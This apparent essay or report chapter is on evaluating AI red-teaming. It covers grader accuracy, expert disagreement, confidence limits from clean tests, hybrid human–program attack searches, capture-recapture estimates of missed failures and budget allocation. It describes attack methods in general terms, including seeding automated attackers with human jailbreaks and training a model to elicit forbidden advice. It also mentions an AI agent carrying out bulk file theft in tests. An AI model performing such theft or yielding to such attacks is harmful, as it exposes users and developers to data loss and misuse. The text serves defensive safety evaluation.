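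In a large test in September 2026, Scale AI used a language model as the grader. An open-weight model produced a violation on 44% of 1,849 prompts, while the two best closed models stayed under 1%. Even substantial grading error would not erase a gap that wide, though it might erase one of two or three points.

Experts can also judge in advance. For *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), 14 specialists wrote 107 biology tasks. In 46 of them, they hid a hazard in the attached data, where a quick look at the request wouldn't reveal it. An AI agent must accept or refuse each task and choose its reasons from a fixed list. A program marks a refusal of a hazardous task as correct only if at least one of those reasons matches one that a human reviewer had assigned. The grading takes little work and is perfectly consistent, but it covers only hazards that the specialists thought of.

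### How far experts disagree

The three experts in Jin and colleagues' study agreed closely about which items were better or worse, but one gave consistently lower scores. That expert's average score for resistance to attack was 51, while the other two averaged 62 and 63. The same expert scored in steps of five and never used the top of the scale for harmfulness. All three worked in the same field, so the difference looks like a personal scoring habit. Averaging the experts' scores reduces its effect. By the standard formula, if a single expert's scores have a reliability of 0.85, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.95.

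Professional background mattered more in Gupta and colleagues' study. Two technical experts, such as chemists or biologists, and two operational experts, such as former police or intelligence officers, rated each plan. If two ratings differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale, or by 30 percentage points on a likelihood, the team brought in another expert. The table shows each group's average estimate of the chance of mass casualties for plans written with the model's help, beside the figure from records of past plots.

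| Field | Technical experts | Operational experts | Threshold from past plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 11% | 19% | 3% |
| Biological | 2.6% | 19.6% | 4% |
| Radiological | 21% | 21% | 2% |

In biology, the operational experts' estimate was more than seven times that of the technical experts. Each group probably saw the obstacles it knew best. For example, a biologist notices the laboratory step that would fail, and a former police officer notices the purchase that would attract attention. But in the radiological field the two groups gave the same average, so different backgrounds don't always lead to different estimates.

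The result in biology depended on how the two groups' differing estimates were combined. Gupta and colleagues compared the lower of the two averages, 2.6%, with the 4% threshold, so the estimate fell below it. Averaging the two groups would have given about 11%, well above the threshold. Using the lower figure is defensible because a plan fails if either its science or its logistics fails. But someone mainly concerned with not missing a threat might prefer the higher one.

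Past plots also give a rough check on calibration. Of 387 known chemical plots, 11 caused at least 100 casualties. No biological or radiological plot in the records did, so for those fields the study used smaller attacks to set an upper bound. Nearly all the experts' averages are far above these figures. The experts may have been overconfident in the plans, as people often are about detailed stories, or the plans may have been better than those of past plotters. It isn't possible to tell which from the records, but they are a reason to treat a stated 20% with caution.

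When raters differ because one knows more chemistry, the better-informed rater's judgment should probably count for more. But a disagreement about whether a joke is hateful may come from the raters' values. In that case, averaging their ratings hides the disagreement instead of correcting an error, and a developer would learn more from seeing who objected.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose a red team tries 300 randomly chosen inputs and finds no failure. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when

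*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01,

so the team can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For any large number *n* of clean trials, the limit is roughly 3/*n*. A service with a million conversations a day could still have almost 10,000 failures a day at that limit, and to bring the limit down to one in a million the team would need about three million clean trials.

The calculation also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to 2%. Another assumption is that future inputs will resemble the ones tested, which is reasonable for ordinary customers if the team sampled from real conversations.

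An attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. If one input in a million makes the chatbot reveal the discount word, 300 random trials have a 99.97% chance of missing it. But someone who finds that input can use it every time, and may post it online. The 1% limit is still correct for random inputs, but it doesn't apply to the attacker's chance of success.

Nasr and colleagues found that a standard attack text from a public collection succeeded 0% of the time on GPT-5 Mini without any added defense. If that figure comes from the same 80 test cases as their other results, the formula gives a limit of about 4%. Their adaptive search program succeeded on 75%. They conclude that a test can never prove a defense robust and can at most show that a serious attempt to break it failed.

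A failed attempt by people who adapt is better evidence than a failed random input, though no simple formula gives its weight. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, people made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or about 320 per scenario if spread evenly across the 37 scenarios. In 24 scenarios, every attempt failed. Such a set of 320 attempts would be worth more than 320 random inputs because motivated people chose them. But the attempts were not independent, and a new idea could break several scenarios at once.

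Trials with human participants often have far less data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether an early version of the Beam model helped novices plan a biological weapon more than another model, Kimi K3, did. One expert scored each participant's final plan against a rubric written by specialists. The report says that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, and that the only possible conclusion is that neither model materially helps novices.

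That conclusion is stronger than such data can support. If none of ten participants had produced a workable plan, the true rate could still be as high as 26% at the same level of confidence. An outlier may be a fluke, or the one person whom a model really helped. Relying on a single expert is also a problem, because a strict one would lower both models' scores equally. That would barely affect a comparison between them but could easily make both look harmless. The report treats the trial as only one piece of evidence about biological risk.

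How reassuring a clean result should be depends on how likely the testers were to find a failure if there was one. Say a developer thinks there is an even chance that a new model has a serious flaw. If the testers would find such a flaw 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 17%.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain flaw, and testers would find the flaw only 20% of the time if it were there. If they find nothing, the chance falls only to 44%. The developer therefore needs a good estimate of the testers' detection rate. Auditing games, in which researchers plant flaws for testers to find, can provide an estimate for similar flaws. Comparing what different testers find provides another estimate.

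### Forecasts that someone could score

Researchers could also ask testers directly for such estimates, but there is very little evidence on how good the estimates would be. Few studies have asked red teamers to predict success rates or the time until a target breaks and then scored the predictions, so no one can say whether testers are closer to weather forecasters, who predict well, or to Tetlock's political experts, who predict poorly. The large contests collected attacks and didn't ask for predictions.

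The habit would take little work to introduce. Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI's testers often record a risk level for each finding, such as low, medium or high, with notes on how they chose it. Nobody can score the accuracy of a "high" rating, because it isn't a probability of a specific event. A tester could also estimate the chance that the same attack will still work on the released model, or that a second expert will call the output dangerous, and the developer could check both estimates within weeks. Experienced attackers are well suited to making the first estimate. The second would test only agreement with other experts, so it can't show that any of them are right about harm.

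Severe overconfidence would soon become visible. If Ann's 90% forecasts were well calibrated and the attacks were independent, she would see six or fewer successes in ten attacks only about 1% of the time.

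## Combining human experts and automated search

Most developers use both people and programs, and the result depends on how they divide the work. A procedure that gives some steps to people and others to programs is a hybrid design. Researchers who study judgment tested several hybrid designs long before anyone attacked a chatbot.

### Three designs from judgment research

In one design, experts supply ratings and a formula combines them. Hillel Einhorn used this design in a study of Hodgkin's disease, published in 1972, that Dawes later made famous.

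A second design averages the expert's forecast with the formula's. Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch tried this in five business forecasting situations in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (1990). Averaging a manager's forecast with a simple statistical model's beat either one alone in all five. On average, it explained 9 percentage points more of the variance than the better of the two, an improvement of 16%.

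Averaging works because some of the errors cancel. If the person's errors have variance *h*, the formula's have variance *m*, and the correlation between them is *ρ*, the errors of the average have variance

(*h* + *m* + 2*ρ*√(*hm*)) / 4.

With *h* = 2, *m* = 1 and unrelated errors, the average has an error variance of 0.75, so it beats the formula alone even though the person's error variance is twice the formula's. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 1.10, and the formula would do better alone. The person must therefore make different mistakes from the formula, as a manager might who knows about a competitor's plans that aren't in the database. A parole board could average two estimates of a prisoner's risk before deciding, although Grove and Meehl were right that it can't both release him and keep him.

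A third design lets people overrule the formula within limits. People often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it forecasts better than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, ran three studies in which participants earned money for accurate forecasts and could choose between their own and an algorithm's. Participants chose the algorithm considerably more often if they could adjust its forecasts, even very slightly, and they forecast better as a result. A limit also reduces the damage when people wrongly treat a case as an exception to the formula. In red teaming, a reviewer might be allowed to raise or lower a finding by one severity class but need a second expert's agreement to move it further.

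### When people take advice from AI

The averaging design needs two judgments made separately. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a test using over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that pooled diagnoses from doctors and AI models were more accurate than doctors or models alone, because doctors and models made different kinds of errors.

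Results are worse when a person sees the AI's answer and then makes the decision. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The table gives the average effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference in performance divided by its standard deviation. A positive number means the combination did better.

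| Experiments | Combination compared with | Average *g* |
|---|---|---|
| All | People alone | +0.64 |
| All | The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | The better of the two alone | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text | The better of the two alone | +0.19 |
| People better than AI | The better of the two alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | The better of the two alone | −0.54 |

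AI usually helped people, but on average the stronger of the two did better alone than both did together. The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, since only 34 of the 370 effect sizes come from such tasks, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant.

One team in the meta-analysis used the same design for several tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI, whereas people who are bad at it reject its good advice.

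Feedback may be a partial remedy. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the same 74 papers and found that only 10 had told participants, in at least some conditions, whether their answers were right. The human–AI combination averaged +0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it. Where the AI also explained its answers, the averages were +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. These differences are tentative, and no experiment varied only the feedback. But few people could learn when to trust an AI from a typical experiment, which had 30 trials and no feedback.

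In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, and their average was +0.22 (95% confidence interval −0.42 to +0.87). This division of work is the arrangement most like hybrid red teaming, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence about it.

Searching for failures also avoids one cause of the losses. When a person overrules a correct AI, the correct answer is lost, but if a program finds a way to extract the garden shop's discount word, that finding remains even if every human tester failed. Adding people to a search can waste money, but it can't lower the number of failures found unless they throw out real ones. The same kind of loss can occur when someone has to decide which findings are genuine or serious.

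### People choose the harms and programs search

In the simplest form of this design, people list the harms that matter and write a rule for recognizing each one. A language model turns each harm into many specific goals, and an attack program tries to achieve them. People then read some of the conversations, including failed attacks, and add any new harms to the list.

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes most of these steps. Staff set the first priorities based on what they know about a model, and outside experts refine or extend them. For one automated method, the company used GPT-4T to generate examples of forbidden advice, such as how to steal a car. It then trained a separate model to get ChatGPT to give each kind of advice, rewarding it for succeeding, matching the particular goal and differing from earlier attacks. So once a person has named the general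 category, a program can help choose the specific goals.

After an exercise with human testers, OpenAI decides whether the findings violate an existing policy or require a new one. It then turns good examples into automated tests for later models. An expert's discovery can therefore protect several generations of a product at little extra cost, although repeating the test detects only the failure the expert already found.

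This design resembles the first one from judgment research, in which experts said what to look for and a formula did the rest. It also has the same weakness, because the program searches only for what is on the list. When CAISI's staff added tasks such as bulk file theft, the agent often carried them out, which shows how much a longer list can matter. I know of no experiment that has compared how many serious failures are found with lists written by experts and lists written by language models.

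### Programs vary the attacks that people find

In this approach, a person finds an attack that works, then a program rewrites it many times and tries the variations on the target and on other scenarios. Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI described such a method in 2024. Starting from a working attack, called seeding, lets the program skip the hardest part of the search, which is finding the first successful attack.

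If a specialist charges $140 an hour and needs five hours to find one new trick, that trick costs $700. A program might then write 1,000 variations for $20, of which 200 work. This lowers the average cost per successful attack to $3.60, but raises the cost per new idea to $720. The variations are useful if the developer wants training data or wants to know how many other scenarios the trick breaks. They don't add to the count of distinct failures, and He and colleagues found that a model trained on many versions of a few strategies may remain vulnerable to others. A developer should therefore give the program several dissimilar attacks to start from.

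OpenAI uses GPT-Red to produce attacks in bulk because, according to its announcement, human exercises yield valuable examples but not in the volume and variety that training requires. The announcement doesn't describe seeding GPT-Red with human attacks, however. The program developed its attacks through self-play, and OpenAI continues to use human testers. The Next Web reports that these testers still catch things GPT-Red misses. Such attacks would make especially good seeds, since the program evidently doesn't find them by itself.

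A developer can also train an attack program on the attacks from a whole contest. The developer would keep the confirmed successes, group near-copies and train the program to imitate what remains. Because many of the contest's attacks will no longer work, the program would then practice on the current target. Finally, the developer would test it on scenarios it has never seen. Attacks that broke the most resistant models are probably the best training material, since those were the ones that carried over to other models in the Gray Swan contest.

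It is hard to tell how much the human data would contribute without comparing a program trained with them to an otherwise identical one trained without them. GPT-Red's result on the copied contest suggests that a program can do well on a contest without that contest's own data.

### Mixed work on Crucible

Mulla and colleagues divided the Crucible users who automated their attacks into two groups. Those who only used automation solved 76.9% of their challenges (160 user-challenge pairs), and those who also worked by hand solved 63.1% (187 pairs). The gap is probably too large to be luck, and it seems at first to count against combining the two methods. Both groups did better than people who worked only by hand.

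"Hybrid" here means only that the same user had at least one automated and one manual session on a challenge. A new session began after a break of more than five minutes. Many people probably tried by hand, got stuck and then wrote a program. Those who succeeded by hand never needed a program, so they aren't counted as hybrid users.

In a hypothetical group of 200 equally skilled people facing the same challenge, 100 begin by hand, and 50 of them solve it that way. The other 50 switch to writing a program, and 30 succeed. The remaining 100 people write a program from the start, and 77 succeed. Beginning by hand is slightly better, with 80 solutions against 77. Yet under the study's categories, the success rate would be 77% for pure automation and 60% for hybrid work, because the study would count the first 50 solutions as manual.

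Labeling errors could add to this bias. The researchers labeled a session automated if either of two judging models classified it that way. A single wrong label was enough to count a manual user as a hybrid user, and someone who needed 15 manual sessions had more chances of getting one than someone who finished in one session. To measure the effect of mixing methods, researchers would have to assign people to a method at random.

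Mulla and colleagues recommend that people find promising lines of attack and programs explore them. That may be good advice, but their figures don't test it, because a hybrid user's program may have been unrelated to what that user had tried by hand.

### Programs generate and experts sort

An attack program can easily produce more apparent successes than experts can read. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automated tool that reported many jailbreaks. The grader had searched only for the harmful phrase from the request, and when people checked, most of the reported jailbreaks were refusals that quoted that phrase.

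The paper shows that this was to be expected. With *a* again as the true success rate, *t* as the share of successes a grader recognizes and *f* as the share of failures it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are genuine is

*t* · *a* / (*t* · *a* + *f* · (1 − *a*)).

The paper estimates *t* at about 0.9 and *f* at about 0.3 for the simple pattern-matching graders that come with most such tools. If 2% of attempts succeed, as on Crucible, only about 6% of the attempts these graders flag are real successes.

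In 10,000 attempts, there would be 200 real successes, and the grader would flag 180 of them along with 2,940 failures. At five minutes per flag, an expert would need 260 hours to review them all. A better grader could filter the flags first. If it also recognized 90% of real successes but wrongly passed only 2% of failures, about 221 flags would remain, nearly three quarters of them genuine, and the expert would need 18 hours. Together, the two graders would miss 38 real successes. This hardly matters if each used the same trick as an attack that got through, but a great deal if one was the only example of its kind. These figures assume that the graders make unrelated mistakes. If both wrongly pass the same odd replies, the expert will have much more to read.

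After this, a program can group the remaining attacks by strategy so that the expert reads a few from each group. The expert should also read a random sample of what the graders rejected to learn what the graders miss.

Research on AI advice suggests hiding the program's severity score until the expert has given a rating, then combining the two by a fixed rule. Otherwise the expert may simply agree with the program, or overrule it when it is right. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reviews earlier studies in which people judged whether two photos showed the same person, and people with AI advice did not surpass the AI's own accuracy in any of them. Experts should also hear how their earlier decisions turned out, for example whether an attack they dismissed later worked again.

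### Trials of people with AI help

No published randomized trial seems to have compared red teamers who had help from an attack program with those who didn't. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) comes closest. Eleven professional testers of generative AI worked first without AI help, then with suggestions based on risk categories, and finally with a tool that also rewrites attacks from the viewpoint of an invented person. The study can show which kinds of help professionals like, but everyone went through the sessions in the same order, so any improvement by the end may just be due to practice.

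Computer security offers more evidence, though it concerns breaking into computer systems rather than finding harmful behavior in models. Most of it comes from contests in which a team proves its success by submitting a secret string called a flag, so nobody has to judge whether the result is harmful.

For *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), Tang, Janis and colleagues ran a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges. They gave 41 of the 95 participants an AI assistant and recorded their messages to it. Under time pressure, many teams that had meant to cooperate with the assistant handed it whole tasks. Novices often gave it vague instructions or repeated the same request, hoping for a better answer. The researchers concluded that participants' instructions limited their results more often than the model's reasoning did.

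Tang and colleagues also ran autonomous agents on the same challenges. The best of 12 combinations of agent software and model scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost $96.32. A team that had to pick one combination in advance might have done worse. The result fits the finding that pairing a person with an AI lowers performance when the AI is the stronger of the two. But 34 of the 41 human participants were undergraduates, and 17 of the 41 had never entered such a contest, so the result doesn't show how an experienced professional would do. People and agents also had trouble with different challenges, which is a reason to use both.

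Experienced teams seem to benefit from AI. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on two contests run by the training company Hack The Box. In the 2026 contest, 17 of the top 25 teams had an AI agent. Agents held 2.7% of the accounts and submitted 4.2% of the flags. But strong teams may have been the first to adopt agents, and Hack The Box doesn't claim the agents caused their success.

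A contest in November 2025 allowed a more direct comparison because teams with and without AI faced the same challenges. Teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the others across the whole field, and at 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. The best teams with AI also worked three to four times faster. However, the only team to finish all 36 challenges did not use AI, and the best team with AI solved 32. AI may therefore help the strongest teams less than ordinary ones, though differences between the people in each group could also explain this pattern.

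The *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (2026) from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, compares human-guided AI with autonomous AI on live targets. Both reduced but did not eliminate the expertise an attacker needed. Autonomous agents often produced noisy, repetitive activity, while human-guided attacks could be quieter. Noise matters little to a developer testing its own chatbot, but it matters when testing whether a real attacker could go undetected.

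### Estimating what everyone missed

If people and programs search separately, a developer can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many failures both have missed. Ecologists estimate the size of a fish population in the same way. They mark and release the fish from one catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Say people find 40 failures, programs find 60, and 20 are on both lists. Programs found half of the failures that people found. If they also found half of all failures, there must be 120. In general, the estimate is

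*N* = *n*₁ · *n*₂ / *m* = 40 × 60 / 20 = 120,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the overlap. Together the lists contain 80 different failures, which leaves 40 unseen.

Sampling error alone makes this figure imprecise. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small numbers, is (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1. It gives a total of 118, with a 95% interval from about 90 to 146, so the number unseen could be from about 10 to 66.

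The larger problem is that people and programs may search different areas. Suppose there are really 100 failures, 50 in long conversations and 50 in planted text. People find 60% of the first kind and 20% of the second. Programs find 40% and 80%, respectively.

| | Long conversations | Planted text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by people | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Found by programs | 20 | 40 | 60 |
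| Found by both | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Estimate | 50 | 50 | 120 |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula again gives 120, but 20 failures are unseen instead of 40. Estimating the two areas separately would have given the right answer. If people and programs had no area in common, the overlap would be zero and the formula would give no answer.

Underestimating the number of failures is more dangerous than overestimating it. Suppose 120 failures occur in English and another 100 only in Swahili, which neither the testers nor the programs tried. The two lists could still contain 40 and 60 failures, with 20 in common, and the estimate would still be 120, although the true number is 220. The estimate is also too low, though by less, if some failures are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone, because the overlap then consists mostly of easy ones.

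Real tools cover different areas. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from a company that sells a code scanner, compared that scanner with AI agents. One agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, found every example the scanner had found of several kinds of flaw, including one that lets an attacker slip commands into a database. It found no examples of several other kinds, and only 8% of the missing limits on resource use. The comparison used the scanner's findings as the answer key, so it can't show what the scanner missed.

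Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the early 1990s to estimate how many defects remain after several people have inspected a document. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, found that it tends to underestimate the number, because software work doesn't fully meet its assumptions. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concluded that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. One combined list from people and another from programs would be equivalent to only two inspectors, so a developer would do better to keep a separate list for each of several testers and programs.

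The estimate can be wrong without showing any sign of it. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) used overlapping records to estimate how many AI agent actions every record had missed. In one test on a working system, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. He then ran a simulation in which records were a fifth more likely to disappear if they described actions that one of the three logs could never capture. The interval was barely wider than before, but it contained the true number only 19% of the time.

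Theodoro also got poor results when he matched records by what an action did instead of by an exact label. Red teams have no exact labels for failures, so they have to agree on what counts as the same failure before they compare lists. If they treat every change of wording as a different failure, the overlap between the lists shrinks and the estimated total grows.

False findings also inflate the estimate. If 15 of the programs' 60 failures aren't real, and none of those 15 is on the people's list, the corrected estimate is 40 × 45 / 20 = 90. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes both problems in a search for citations within a text, where one list held citations by label and the other held citations by name. The estimate rose because the lists had little in common, since an author needs only one of the two, and because some of the matches by name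 were wrong.

Seeding biases the estimate in the other direction. If the developer gives the programs all 40 human findings, they may reproduce 15 that they had missed. Their list grows to 75 and the overlap to 35, so the estimate falls to about 86. The estimated number of unseen failures drops from 40 to 6, although nobody has found anything new. People and programs should therefore search independently and share their findings only after the developer has compared the lists.

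### Where to spend the next dollar

A developer with a fixed budget wants to find as many serious and distinct failures as possible. Let *V*(*x*, *y*) be the expected number of distinct failures, weighted by severity, from spending *x* on people and *y* on programs. If moving a dollar from programs to people would raise *V*, the current division can't be the best one, and the same is true in reverse. At the best division, the last dollar buys the same amount on both sides:

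∂*V*/∂*x* = ∂*V*/∂*y*,

unless one side is so much more productive that it should get everything. Usually both get something, because each side finds its easiest failures first and then slows down.

Nobody knows *V*, but a developer can look at what the most recent batch of work produced. For each method, the return is

*r* = (total severity of the new, distinct and confirmed failures) / (total cost, including grading).

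The next part of the budget goes to the method with the highest *r*. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes most of the measurements this requires, including unique confirmed failures per unit of time, their severity, how much they differ from known attacks, and how often experts reject a reported success. Counting failures per dollar instead of per hour allows a direct comparison between people and programs.

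The table gives an invented example in which a critical failure counts for 10 points, a medium one for 3 and a minor one for 1.

| Last batch | Attack program | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, including grading | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Confirmed successes | 300 | 12 |
| New and distinct failures | 10 | 6 |
| Critical, medium, minor | 0, 1, 9 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Points | 12 | 28 |
| Points per $1,000 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

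The specialists should get the next dollar, even though the program had 25 times as many successes and cost half as much. If a critical failure counted for only 5 points, the specialists would score 1.8 and the next dollar would go to the program instead. The developer should settle the weights before seeing the results so that it can't choose weights that favor the method it already prefers.

A method's past results can overstate what it will find next. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised a simple way to estimate the chance that the next find will be of a new kind, which is to divide the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of finds so far. If 6 of the program's 300 successes used a strategy that appeared only once, its next success has about a 2% chance of using a new one. If 6 of the specialists' 12 successes did, their chance is about 50%. The estimate holds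 only if each method keeps working as before, so it doesn't apply to a program that has just received a new set of seeds.

When critical failures are rarely found, one batch is weak evidence of how well a method works. If specialists find an average of one critical failure per two batches, and the finds are independent, about 61% of batches will contain none. A developer would therefore often be wrong to dismiss its specialists after one empty batch. It should average results over several batches and reserve a minimum amount of resources for each method, or it will never learn whether a neglected one has improved. This protection matters most for open-ended searches for unlisted harms, which may find nothing for months.

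Training an attacker like GPT-Red takes an enormous amount of computing before it finds anything, so a developer can't evaluate the spending in small steps. For a project like this, the developer has to compare the total expected return, including the value of the attacks as training data, with the total cost.

The developer should measure again after each model release. A program will find less once the developer has trained a model on its attacks, as GPT-Red did against GPT-5.6. A new ability, such as speech, may raise the return on human testing because no good automated test exists yet. OpenAI expects that people will need more knowledge to judge the output of stronger models, which would make each confirmed finding more expensive. Automated reruns of old findings are cheap and still worth doing on every release, but they should have a separate budget because they aren't meant to find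 anything new.
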